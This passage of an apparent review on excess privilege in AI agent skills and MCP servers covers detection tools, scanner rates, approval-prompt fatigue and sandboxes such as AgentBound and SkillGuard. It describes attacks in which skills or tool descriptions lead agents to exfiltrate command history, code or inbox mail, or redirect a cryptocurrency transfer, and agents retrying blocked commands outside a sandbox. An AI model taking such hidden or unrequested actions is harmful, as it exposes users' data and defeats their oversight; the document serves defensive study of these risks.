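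Suppose the user asks to see the graph for the last seven days. The agent needs to read the local log, compute the graph and display it. But the skill also instructs the agent to send the report to a recipient on the messaging service Telegram, and to collect and send out identifiers of the computer, network settings and traces of past commands. The user gets the graph and may never notice that the agent collected or sent anything.

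Sending the report would be right if the user had asked for it, but no request to a work tracker would easily justify sending the command history.

SkillScope examines such a skill in five steps:

1. It draws a graph of the skill's actions. Each action has a source (instructions or code), an operation and an object, such as "instructions, send, report". Links show the order of actions, the flow of data, and where the instructions call a script and get its result. A parser extracts the structure of the code, and a language model helps interpret the prose.
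2. A language model compares each action with the skill's declared purpose. It keeps the actions that look out of place, and those that could be right for one request and wrong for another.
3. For each remaining action, the system finds the paths through the graph that lead to it. A language model writes a user request to match each path, with a small test file or repository if the task needs one.
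4. An agent carries out the request twice in an isolated environment, first with the original skill and then with the suspect action removed. If the action is buried in a script, SkillScope disables only that function, so that the rest still runs.
5. A language model applies two tests to the recorded runs.

The first test is whether the request authorises the action, including its data, destination and side effects. The second is whether the action is unnecessary, meaning that the task still succeeds without it, even if the output differs. For action a and request p,

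excessive(a, p) = not authorised(a, p) or unnecessary(a, p).

Sending the report fails both tests when the user asks only for the graph. It passes both when the user writes "Generate the report and send it to Alex on Telegram", because the task would be incomplete without sending it.

### From 200 labelled skills to 68,312

Wu and colleagues labelled 200 skills by hand, half of which had excessive actions. SkillScope, which replays the task, found 95 of the 100 excessive skills and wrongly flagged six of the others. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 94.53%. When a language model judged necessity without seeing any runs, the score fell to 79.22% and false alarms rose to 25.

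SkillScope then checked 68,312 skills from two marketplaces. It found at least one suspect action in 8,328 of them and confirmed an excessive action in 6,590, or 9.6% of the total.

The labelled test suggests that this figure could be much too high. If the error rates from the test also held in the marketplaces, the true share would be

(observed share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

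= (9.6% − 6%) ÷ (95% − 6%),

or about 4%. More than half of the 6,590 would then be false alarms, because a 6% error rate produces many mistakes when most skills are fine.

In a later manual audit, however, reviewers checked 300 of the confirmed skills and upheld 94.16% after weighting. For that figure to be right, the false alarm rate in the marketplaces would have to be around 0.6%, a tenth of the rate in the labelled test. This is plausible, since the labelled skills average 10.6 actions each and the marketplace skills only 1.1, so there are far fewer chances for a mistake. But the reviewers worked from evidence SkillScope had assembled, including its own explanation of each case, so they may have been too inclined to agree.

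The audit covered only what SkillScope had flagged, so it also couldn't detect problems that SkillScope had missed. Nearly 60,000 skills passed the initial screening and never went through the two runs.

Most confirmed cases come from instructions. Excessive actions appear in the instructions of 5,541 skills and in the code of 1,498, with 449 skills in both groups. A scanner that reads only scripts would miss 5,092 of the 6,590 affected skills. Instructions account for more cases mainly because skills contain many more instructions than scripts. The screening marked similar shares of actions as suspect, 15.6% in instructions and 13.9% in code.

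### Generated requests and model judgements

Whether an action counts as excessive can depend on how the language model phrases the test request, and one confirmed request is enough to count the whole skill as excessive.

The F1 score doesn't show whether the requests are realistic, because the human annotators also built their requests from paths through a graph, though they checked the graph by hand. A better test would use requests that people had actually typed.

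Accuracy also depends on which model is the judge. Wu and colleagues tested four models on the same 737 pairs of an action and a request. GPT-5.1, their default, judged 669 correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged 588 correctly. Yet the two models flagged almost the same number as excessive, 505 and 498 respectively. Similar totals are therefore weak evidence that two judges agree on which actions are excessive.

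People may not agree on this either. Wu and colleagues had two annotators inspect each skill and a third resolve disputes, but they don't report how often the first two agreed. A related privacy study, *SkillPrivus* (Fernandez-Espinosa, Ngong and colleagues, 2026), suggests that agreement could be low. It used a language model to judge whether skills handle personal data appropriately for their stated purpose. The model's verdicts matched those of human annotators 83.2% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.35. Chance alone would therefore have produced about 74% agreement, presumably because most of the cases were easy to call acceptable.

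Another problem with replay is that agents don't behave identically every time. SkillScope compares one original run with one altered run, so the altered run may fail for reasons unrelated to the missing action. Running the unaltered skill twice would show how often this happens. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the instability but don't report such a control.

### Unnecessary but authorised

A skill can take actions that the user has authorised but the task doesn't need. For example, a user might tell the agent to look at anything in a folder, and the skill might then read 20 files when two would do. The user has allowed all 20 reads, but SkillScope would count the other 18 as excessive if the task succeeded without them. That fits Saltzer and Schroeder's "least set of privileges".

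Conversely, a task can require an action that the user hasn't authorised. How often this occurs depends on how strictly the judge reads the request, because users rarely list intermediate steps, such as installing the software needed to convert a document.

The published counts don't separate the two tests, but an experiment on repairing skills gives some indication of how often they give different results. When Wu and colleagues deleted every confirmed excessive action, the agent completed only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks, because actions that were unnecessary for one request were often needed for another. When they made the actions conditional on the request, the agent completed all 249. This suggests that few of the blocked actions were both unauthorised and necessary for the same task, because otherwise some of those tasks would have failed.

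*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) defines excess more leniently, as authority above a reviewed limit set for each task. The limit covers six kinds of authority, including changing data, reaching outside systems and reading secrets. The 18 extra files would probably not count as excess if the limit covered the folder. This avoids penalising harmless extra steps, but someone has to set a sensible limit for every task.

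### Rewriting the skill

SkillScope repairs a skill by adding a condition that must be met before each excessive action. For deep-work, the agent may send only the report, only to Telegram, and only if the user explicitly asks to send or sync it. SkillScope derives each condition by separating the test requests that justified the action from those that didn't.

When the excessive action is in the instructions, SkillScope writes the condition into SKILL.md as ordinary text. Actions in code are harder to handle because they may be mixed in with useful work. A language model splits the script into separate parts, and new text is added to SKILL.md to specify which part to run for each kind of request.

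In tests on the 95 excessive skills that SkillScope had detected, the rewriting cut excessive actions by 88.56%, from 472 to 54, counting an action once for each request that triggered it. Thirteen skills still performed at least one excessive action. When the rewritten skills ran in four commercial coding agents, between 27 and 38 of the original 279 distinct excessive actions remained. These results may somewhat overstate the effect of the rewriting, because the tests appear to have reused the requests that shaped the conditions.

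The conditions are only instructions, and the agent can fail to follow them. Wu and colleagues found that the agent sometimes missed a restriction because of long surrounding text. A condition can also be too loose. The one in their example specifies Telegram but no account, so a request to send the report to Alex might also permit a message to a recipient the skill's author chose.

Rewriting a skill also leaves the agent's access unchanged. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes three sources of excess privilege: access the task never needs, access granted too early, and access kept after use. A rewritten skill can still have all three. Removing that access would take a sandbox or narrower credentials.

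### Why the published rates differ

SkillScope's 9.6% is low compared with other published figures for skills. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, report a vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills, and Pandey and colleagues' scanner found an elevated capability in about 70% of listings. These studies count different things:

| System | Skills counted | Share | What puts a skill in the count |
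|---|---|---|---|
| SkillScope | 6,590 of 68,312 | 9.6% | An action that at least one test request didn't need or authorise |
| SkillScan (Liu and colleagues' system) | 8,126 of 31,132 | 26.1% | At least one of 14 risky patterns |
| SkillPrivus | 307 of 563 | 54.5% | A use of personal data judged inappropriate |
| Metano Labs' scanner | 4,431 of 6,309 | 70.2% | Evidence of at least one elevated capability |

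SkillScan searches text and code for risky patterns, then has a language model review the candidates. One of its 14 patterns, "excessive permissions", means access beyond the skill's stated function, whatever the user asked for. Others include hidden instructions, disguised code and dependencies with no fixed version.

Of all skills, 12.8% have only low-severity patterns, almost half of the 26.1% total, and 5.2% have a high-severity one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the total includes both malicious and careless practice, and advise reading it as "patterns warranting review". The mixture is clearest in security tools, 67.4% of which SkillScan flagged. When the researchers reviewed 60 of the flagged tools, about two-thirds appeared to be doing their legitimate job.

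Measurement error explains little of the gap between 26.1% and 9.6%. In a check of 200 skills, SkillScan had a precision of 86.7% and a recall of 82.5%. Correcting for both raises the 26.1% estimate only to 26.5%, because the false alarms and misses nearly cancel out. Allowing for sampling error and inconsistent model verdicts, Liu and colleagues estimate that the true share is between 23% and 30%.

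The 70% figure is an even weaker measure of excess, because a skill that runs a project's tests has to execute commands and so counts as having an elevated capability even if it does nothing else. At least 1,250 of these listings score zero on Pandey and colleagues' scale of exposure. Their closest match to SkillScope's measure is a finding that the agent's authority expands beyond the task, which they report for 776 listings (12.3%). That is fairly close to 9.6%, and the skills come from the same two marketplaces. But a language model reached this finding by reading the skills, without testing whether a task would still succeed if an action were removed.

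In SkillPrivus, Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues collected 726 skills but calculated their rate from only the 563 that handle personal data. The rate would be 42.3% if calculated from all 726.

The groups behind these rates are not subsets of one another, so subtracting one rate from another would not show, for example, that 60% of skills have powerful capabilities but use them properly. SkillScan can count a skill for an unpinned dependency even if the skill does nothing excessive, and a skill can do more than a particular request needs without matching any of SkillScan's patterns.

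Rates also vary widely for the same set of skills. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from one marketplace. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them (31%), but all five agreed on only 33 (0.12%). The rate reported for that marketplace therefore depends heavily on how many scanners must agree before a skill is counted. *After the Party* (2026) found a similar spread on another marketplace, where at least one of three scanners flagged 24,148 of 61,990 skills and all three flagged 446.

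Holzbauer and colleagues also re-examined 2,887 flagged cases alongside the code repositories the skills came from, and only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This is good evidence that scanners overstate how many skills are malicious, but it doesn't show that the other cases follow least privilege, because a skill can fit its repository and still upload a report that the user wanted to keep local.

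Scanners disagree partly because they report different problems in the same skill. In *Skill or Threat?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) translated four scanners' reports on 386 skills into a common set of attack mechanisms. Of the resulting skill-mechanism pairs, 79.9% were each reported by only one scanner. For example, one skill for sending voice messages gave a script an access token on the command line. One scanner blocked the skill for unsafe credential handling, another passed it but complained about missing user warnings, and the other two passed it without mentioning the token.

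## Why developers and users grant too much

An audit can find an unnecessary permission, but it rarely shows why a developer requested it or why a user granted it. Researchers have measured some of users' behaviour by watching people answer approval prompts and counting the rules in their settings. Researchers mostly infer developers' reasons from the code and instructions that developers publish.

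### One broad key is the easiest setup

Many tool servers are thin layers over an existing online service. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites a finding by Mastouri and colleagues that 92% of MCP tools are bare wrappers around a programming interface. The simplest credential for such a server is a key to the whole interface, because with it, no tool will fail for lack of permission. This is an inference because the 92% figure describes how developers build tools, not which keys users give them.

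The evidence about setup guides is better. The database instructions that Ma and colleagues examined usually specified a higher class of access than the code used, so a user who follows them grants too much without deciding to. The guide writers may have wanted instructions that work on every reader's database, but the study did not examine their motives.

A developer also has little to gain from requesting fewer permissions. As with Android apps, people notice a missing permission but usually overlook an unnecessary one, and if the unnecessary one causes harm, the user, not the developer, loses data. This is an inference from incentives, and it can't fully explain the problem, because users also write very broad rules for their own agents, where they bear the risk themselves.

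Other researchers blame the protocol. *Exposed by Design* attributes insecure remote servers to a protocol that was designed for local use and then extended to network connections without suitable security defaults. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) points to gaps in the specification that leave each project to make its own security decisions. Both explanations are inferred from flaws in finished software, as is the claim that a missing path-check function explains the faulty checks in TypeScript servers.

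Access also tends to stay in place once granted. Microsoft's *MCP02*, a security guide, warns that permissions grow as servers gain features and rarely shrink again, but gives no figures. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) has some indirect evidence. Of 6,145 agent configuration files, 58% had a single commit, meaning nobody had recorded a change since adding the file. But two-thirds of the files were less than six months old, so many may not have needed a change yet.

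### Few ways to ask for less

MCP has no shared list of permissions, so a developer who wants to request less access has no standard way to say so. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well the familiar broad scopes of read, write and admin describe what MCP tools can do. Three people labelled 120 tools by their capabilities, such as spend, send or delete. Yan then assigned each tool a scope and expanded it into the same labels. These matched the human labels exactly for only 16.7% of tools, compared with 72.5% for labels a language model assigned from each tool's description.

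Broad scopes matched a tool's main action much better, with 75.8% agreement, but they add or omit other consequences. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so broad scopes might fit ordinary tools better.

Users seem to want narrower choices. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 81% were more willing to grant access when it had a clear boundary, and 56% wanted finer controls.

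*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a small test of such controls. The researchers gave 16 people a version of "Always Allow" that applied only within a specific boundary. The participants used it more often than the ordinary version, which let the tool do anything. Because the limits were built into the design, the useful finding is that people willingly accepted them. These studies show that existing permissions fit poorly and that there is unmet demand for narrower ones. It is still an inference that developers ask for too much because they have no way to ask for less.

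### What host applications ask before a tool runs

The MCP specification recommends keeping a human in the loop, but each host application's developer decides how. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) examined 1,723 open-source host applications. They ran 46 searches on GitHub, dropped very small projects and those with fewer than ten stars, and used a language model to pick out host applications from almost 7,000 candidates. AI assistants make up 69% of the collection, and most of the rest are tools for building and testing AI systems.

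A second model then looked in the code for three kinds of oversight:

| Kind | Effect | Share of applications |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking approval | A call waits until the user allows or denies it | 37.2% |
| Allowlist | Only servers or tools that the user has enabled can run, with no further prompt | 77.2% |
| Logging | The application records activity but stops nothing | 90.8% |

The most common combination, found in 40.0% of applications, is logging and an allowlist but no blocking approval step. Another 32.3% have all three controls. One in five applications has neither an approval step nor an allowlist, so the model can call any tool on any connected server.

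In the 62.8% of applications without blocking approval, a user who connects a server or enables a tool is in effect approving every later call, whatever its arguments. The other 37.2% may not prompt the user every time either. 5ire, which is one of them, lets the user choose "always" to skip later prompts for a tool.

The model checked at most 20 code files for oversight and counted an approval step only if they clearly showed one, so it may have missed some. The error is probably small, because the model's labels were 96.5% accurate in a manual check of 30 applications. A larger problem is that the study counts each application once, however many people use it, and leaves out closed products. Some applications also have a good reason to lack approval prompts, since a proxy that passes messages between other programs may have no user to ask.

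Majeed and colleagues connect the variation to the lack of a standard oversight mechanism. That is plausible, but they studied code and did not ask developers for their reasons.

### Prompts that people stop reading

Prompt fatigue is older than agents. Salerno and colleagues summarise earlier research, which found that Android users paid little attention to permission requests and often misunderstood them, and that repeated security warnings made people less attentive. Agents make the decision harder because the user has to judge both a command that the agent chose partway through a task and whether that command fits the task.

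In one survey, 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, who sometimes turned the prompts off, complained that otherwise "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the *Options, Not Clicks* study, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. But *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that users grant less after an agent makes mistakes.

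People's behavior looks worse than their own reports of it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Most requests are harmless and approving them is correct, so neither figure proves inattention. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they engage more when there is something substantial to judge. Plans may also be wrong more often.

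An experiment in the August post is stronger evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The drop is consistent with prompt fatigue, though testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Fatigue built up during the session can't explain why about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may have already had the habit of approving prompts, or not understood the command. Their own files weren't at risk either, so people working on real projects might do better. Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it published the experiment to justify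 replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

Approval prompts are often uninformative. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports of agents misusing files. An uninformative prompt contributed in 31 of them. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the script. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to run without asking.

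People also approve excessive actions that they probably understood. In Yan's main experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Each prompt described the action in plain language. The 34 participants who decided on every action separately approved 40% of the excessive ones. They spent less than two and a half minutes in total on the 18 decisions, so fatigue is unlikely to be the main reason. Of these participants, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. They seem to have judged actions by how useful or risky they were rather than by whether they had asked for them.

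Another 35 participants first set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked about an excessive action, they approved it 67% of the time, more often than the people who had set no rules. Yan did not assign everyone in this group at random, so that comparison is less reliable than the counts for this group alone. But "ask" protected these participants very little, because they had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

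### Approvals that outlast the prompt

Users who tire of prompts often write a standing rule. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. It reports that 5% allow every command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can start any other program. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule, so the share of users with a very broad rule is either about 48% or about 24%.

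A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers an Anthropic study, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users give the agent more freedom. These habits may have mattered less since August 2026, when the automated check became the default on several plans. Claude Code ignores the broadest permission rules while the check is active.

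If a developer saves an agent's settings in a shared code repository, everyone who copies the repository also receives the approval rules in those settings. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such rules in 3,171 public repositories. Of these, 2,660 were "setups" that combined at least two kinds of agent configuration, and the rest were collections of skills.

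In 67 setups (2.5%), the settings approved either every shell command or a program that can run arbitrary code. In 101 (3.8%), a skill had a similarly broad allowed-tools list. At least one of these was true of 165 setups (6.2%). The study's headline figure of 15.4% is higher mainly because it includes tool servers with no fixed version, which is a different problem.

The 2.5% is far below Anthropic's figures for individual users. The two aren't directly comparable, since one counts repositories and the other counts people, but most broad approvals probably stay in personal settings. The rate is 12.6% among the 533 setups that had settings files or hooks (commands that run automatically at certain moments).

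The host application determines whether a shared approval takes effect. Kapner and colleagues originally counted rules that approved any use of "find", a file-search program that can also start other programs. They removed 62 findings after learning from the documentation that Claude Code still prompts the user before "find" starts another program. Claude Code also no longer applies project settings that turn off all prompts. The researchers didn't measure how many risky rules their scanner missed, or whether the ones it found harmed anyone.

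### The case for broad access

Some broad grants are sensible. A weather lookup tool needs few permissions, but the permissions needed by a tool that runs shell commands or free-form database queries depend on the task. A coding agent may have to read a settings file in the home directory, or install a package in a folder that several projects share. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes that blocked test suites, builds and access to graphics processors, and conclude that fixed policies written in advance don't suit such work.

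Their evidence shows that the problem is real, but not how common it is. They link 130 of the 290 reports to rigid policies, a category that covers both overly loose and overly strict policies. Overly strict policies can also lead users to remove protections. One user switched off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The choice can be put as a comparison of costs. Suppose a narrow policy wrongly blocks an agent k times a week, at a cost of c each time. A broad policy avoids those interruptions but adds a probability q each week of an accident that costs L. The broad policy is cheaper on average if

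k × c > q × L.

A programmer who runs an agent on a spare machine with a copy of public code has a small L, so broad access is probably the right choice. On a laptop that holds an employer's passwords, L could be enormous. Users experience the interruptions every day but have little idea of q, so they may well underestimate the right-hand side. They can't estimate q from the 290 reports either, because those include only cases where something went wrong or a researcher found a weakness.

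Users can also reduce L while leaving the agent free to work. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), a social science study that used coding agents to analyse data, includes its Claude Code settings. They allow every shell command and file edit without a prompt, but turn on a sandbox, block web searches and common download commands, and deny access to folders that hold login keys. The unrestricted shell rule would still count as a broad approval under Kapner and colleagues' definition. The rule alone doesn't show whether the approval is excessive, because that depends on how well the sandbox works and what the analysis needed.

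## Permission manifests and sandboxes

Confining a tool server requires working out what access it needs and enforcing that limit from outside the server. AgentBound, which Bühler and colleagues presented at the software engineering conference FSE in 2026, does both. A permission manifest lists the kinds of access a server needs, and a container blocks everything else. A container is an isolated environment where a program can reach only the files and network connections its operator allows.

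### From a manifest to a confined server

An AgentBound manifest is a short JSON file that would ship with the server. Server authors choose from 18 capabilities, such as reading files, running system commands and using the camera. Bühler and colleagues derived the list by matching 16 uses of AI agents to Android permissions. They then removed permissions that only make sense on a phone and added desktop ones, such as reading environment variables.

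Simplified, the manifest for a server that fetches web pages looks like this:

```json
{
  "description": "Fetches web pages and returns their text",
  "permissions": ["mcp.ac.network.client"]
}
```

A single permission covers outgoing connections in general, and the user narrows it to particular sites when the server starts. In the paper's example, an agent writes documentation for a software project using a file server and a web server. The user lets the file server read the project folder and write one README file, and lets the web server contact one documentation site. If a server only contacts one service, its author can put that service's address in the manifest in advance. AgentBound aborts the run if the agent requests a kind of access that the manifest doesn't list. The declared access, D, is therefore the upper limit, and the granted access, G, is the part of D that the user approves.

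Suppose the documentation site is docs.example.org. Two requests to the web server then go as follows:

1. At launch, the container looks up the site's numerical network address, adds it to the firewall's list of permitted destinations, and blocks all other outgoing traffic.
2. The model requests a page from docs.example.org. The server opens a connection, the firewall finds the address on its list, and the page comes back.
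3. Hostile text in a tool description leads the model to send the project's code to malicious.org through the same tool. The server tries to connect, but the address isn't on the list, and the connection fails.

The firewall blocks the second request even though the model was tricked and the server's code contains no check. It would also block the connection if the server were malicious. MCP-FSD's confined test runs used a similar barrier around files, but a language model inferred that boundary, whereas the user sets it in AgentBound.

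The network barrier has two weaknesses. The firewall checks IP addresses, so it can't distinguish between sites that share one, as sites with the same hosting provider often do. The container also installs the server's package before it restricts network access. A malicious installation script could apparently then send out files from any folder the user had approved.

### What popular servers need

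Bühler and colleagues generated manifests for 296 of the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars in the PulseMCP directory. A language model read each server's code and documentation and drafted five manifests, and a second model merged them into one. The most common capabilities were:

| Capability | Share of servers |
|---|---|
| Outgoing network connections | 83.1% |
| Reading environment variables | 79.6% |
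| Reading files | 74.1% |
| Writing files | 49.3% |

The shares for network connections and file reading add up to 157%, so at least 57% of the servers need both. A manifest that listed only general capabilities would let all of those servers read a private file and send it anywhere. Most of AgentBound's protection therefore comes from limiting access to specific folders and sites, so it depends on what the user approves. A user who approves the whole home directory restores most of the excess access. However, AgentBound prompts the user when a server starts, which is much less often than before every tool call.

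### How accurate the manifests are

To check the manifests, Bühler and colleagues opened issues in the repositories of 96 servers and asked the maintainers whether the listed capabilities were correct and complete. The maintainers of 71 servers (74%) didn't answer. The others accepted 17 manifests and rejected four, and four were still under discussion.

The paper's reported accuracy of 80.9% matches 17 acceptances out of the 21 final verdicts. With so few verdicts, the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 92%. Counting the four unresolved cases as errors would lower the accuracy to 68%. The maintainers who answered may also differ from the 71 who didn't, for instance by caring more about security.

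One maintainer objected that a server calling only online services did not need to read files. Another wanted access limited to named environment variables, which AgentBound already handles when the user gives consent. Others suggested separating required capabilities from optional ones, so that a user could refuse a feature without breaking the server.

No maintainer reported a missing capability, and the paper counts this as 100% recall. But a maintainer who replies "It's accurate, thanks" may not have searched the code for omissions. Two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 of the servers and found that the generated versions omitted some capabilities, including four for one server.

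The generated and handwritten manifests agreed on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions, or 96.4%. Most of those decisions were easy, because few servers use capabilities such as a camera or Bluetooth. The average server needs roughly three of the 17 capabilities compared, so an empty manifest would have been right on about four in five decisions. By a stricter measure, 28 of the 48 generated manifests (58%) matched the handwritten one exactly, and 14 more differed by one capability.

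The paper reports that 23 of the 29 disagreements were omissions and six were unnecessary entries. This is hard to reconcile with its reported recall of 0.96 and precision of 0.94, because recall would normally be the lower figure if omissions outnumbered unnecessary entries. It matters which error is more common, because an omission breaks a feature while an unnecessary entry grants needless access.

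Each researcher spent eight hours writing manifests by hand for 24 servers, or 20 minutes per server. That is little work for a popular server's author. AgentBound also works without the author's cooperation, because a host application's developer could write or generate the manifest and run the server unmodified.

### What the container stops

Bühler and colleagues tested AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It blocked all the attacks on eight servers, some on one, and none on the other five. In one attack it blocked, a maps server switched to a different internet address while running, and the container refused the connection because the approved permissions covered only Google's maps service. The researchers approved the permissions themselves, so the results are for a user who chooses the right folders and sites.

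The failures mostly involved misuse of permitted access. One server's tool description led the agent to change the recipient of a cryptocurrency transfer made through another server. The transfer went through an approved service, so the container did not block it. In another case, a server passed unchecked text to its database, and the container had to allow the database connection for the server to work. MAP's ceilings on database queries have the same weakness, since a server permitted to write can still write the wrong data.

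The container slows a server too little to justify running it unconfined. It adds an average of 0.6 milliseconds per operation on a Mac and 0.29 on a Linux machine, and roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds at start-up. The start-up figure excludes downloading and installing the server's package, so a first launch could be slower.

The AgentBound prototype limits servers' access to files, environment variables and network addresses. Finer control of the clipboard, location and camera would require a separate trusted program on the user's machine. AgentBound relies on Docker and the Linux kernel, so a flaw in either could let a server escape its container.

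### Checking a skill's tool calls

A container suits a tool server because the server is a separate process. A skill works inside the agent's session and has no separate process to put in a container. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks the agent's tool calls instead.

Each skill has a manifest with permissions such as READ_FILE and POST_WEB. An entry can allow an action, deny it or require the user's confirmation, and can restrict it to certain folders. Before each tool call, the host application runs SkillGuard, which translates the call into a permission and looks for it in the manifest. This check works even if the agent ignores its instructions, unlike the conditions SkillScope writes into a skill's text.

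Shell commands are harder to check because a command can start a script that does almost anything. SkillGuard has a language model read the command and any script it refers to, list the permissions they need, and compare these with the manifest. In one test, a skill for editing Word documents contained an added "backup" step that would have sent the document to an outside server. The model identified that the script would post data to the web, which the manifest didn't permit, and SkillGuard blocked it.

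SkillGuard is a weaker barrier than a container because the model can misread a script. Once SkillGuard lets a command run, it can't control what the command does, whereas a sandbox would still apply.

Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard with 50 tasks from a public benchmark that adds malicious instructions to ordinary skills. Each task had one version with the instructions blended into the skill and another with them in plain view. For the blended version, the attack success rate fell from 35.3% to 20.7%, and for the obvious version, it fell from 36.7% to 18.0%. The results varied widely between three coding agents, all running small models:

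| Agent | Successful attacks out of 100, without and with SkillGuard | Legitimate tasks completed, without and with SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 67 → 45 | 39 → 39 of 42 |
| Codex CLI | 36 → 10 | 40 → 32 of 41 |
| Claude Code | 5 → 3 | 29 → 29 of 41 |

Overall, the agents completed 80.6% of legitimate tasks, down from 87.1%, and used 24.7% more tokens (the units of text a model processes). All the lost tasks were in Codex, which also had the largest reduction in attacks. Pan and colleagues suggest that missing manifest entries made SkillGuard block legitimate actions. Two of the researchers wrote those manifests after reading the skills and sometimes running them, so even careful authors can leave out something a skill needs.

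The researchers wrote the manifests from the safe versions of the skills. In a marketplace, an attacker would write the manifest for a malicious skill and could declare every permission the attack needed. A reviewer or user would then have to notice that the list was too long for the skill's job. The test better models a skill that someone tampers with after an honest author has declared its permissions.

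Pan and colleagues consider their results a lower bound on protection because the test automatically approved every declared permission that required confirmation. Real users might refuse some of them, but in the experiments on approval prompts, people refused surprisingly few dangerous requests.

Some attacks succeeded by using permissions the skill legitimately needed. An email skill forwarded every message in the inbox to an outsider, relying on the same permissions it used to send ordinary mail. Another skill changed politically sensitive words in a document it was supposed to edit. Pan and colleagues propose limiting network permissions to particular domains or addresses. That would help when an attack contacts a new site, but not when it sends mail through the user's normal email service.

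SkillGuard's permission vocabulary has a category for 1,407 of the 1,408 mentions of protected resources that two of the researchers found in 784 marketplace skills. The email attack shows that these categories can still be too coarse.

### Auditing a server before installing it

A third tool, mcp-sec-audit, reports what a server can do and leaves enforcement to the user. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes its static and dynamic checks. The static check searches Python code and tool descriptions for keywords associated with capabilities such as reading files and running commands. The dynamic check runs the server in a container, sends test inputs to its tools, and records the files, commands and connections the server uses.

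On nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the static check flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript ones, because it can't yet analyse that language. The dynamic check flagged all nine, but the test included no safe servers, so it doesn't measure how often the tool raises false alarms. Five of the JavaScript servers received the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although their flaws ranged from hidden instructions to outdated packages. The monitor may have been responding mainly to behaviour the servers had in common.

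In another test, mcp-sec-audit detected 367 of 491 poisoned tool descriptions (74.7%). The paper also reports a 100% detection rate for those with explicit signs of a capability, but that rate excludes the 124 that the tool missed.

The tool identifies capabilities but doesn't compare them with what the server's job requires, even though the paper's title uses the word "over-privileged". The tool's advice is sensible but general, such as giving the server only the folders it needs and making them read-only where possible. The dynamic check could help someone draft a manifest, but it would miss access needed only for features the test didn't exercise.

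### Which host applications use a sandbox

Several coding tools include a sandbox, but most use it to confine the agent's shell commands rather than local tool servers. The details below come from documentation dated between June and November 2026: Anthropic's pages on Claude Code, VS Code's *MCP configuration reference*, Cursor's *Run Modes*, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* page for its coding agent, Codex.

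| Application | Sandbox on by default | Local tool servers inside it |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code | No | Yes, if the user turns it on for each server |
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Cursor | Yes, in the recommended mode | No, only shell commands |
| Codex | Yes | Not specified |

None of the four describes a default sandbox for local tool servers. In Claude Code, these servers run with the user's full access even when the sandbox is on. Anthropic's solution is to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox program. The code editor Zed has a similar gap because its sandbox restricts only the agent's terminal and web-fetching tools.

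Skills benefit more from these sandboxes because an agent normally runs their scripts as shell commands. In Claude Code, however, if a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside. A rule that lets the command run without a prompt also approves the retry, so a user who has allowed all Python commands may have also allowed Python to run outside the sandbox. Users can turn these retries off. By default, Claude Code also runs commands without a sandbox if the sandbox can't start, for example because a required program is missing.

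Cursor handles calls to tool servers separately. In the recommended mode, a call runs immediately if it is on the user's list of approved actions. Otherwise, a language model reviews it. The review can stop a harmful call, but it doesn't limit what the server process does on its own.

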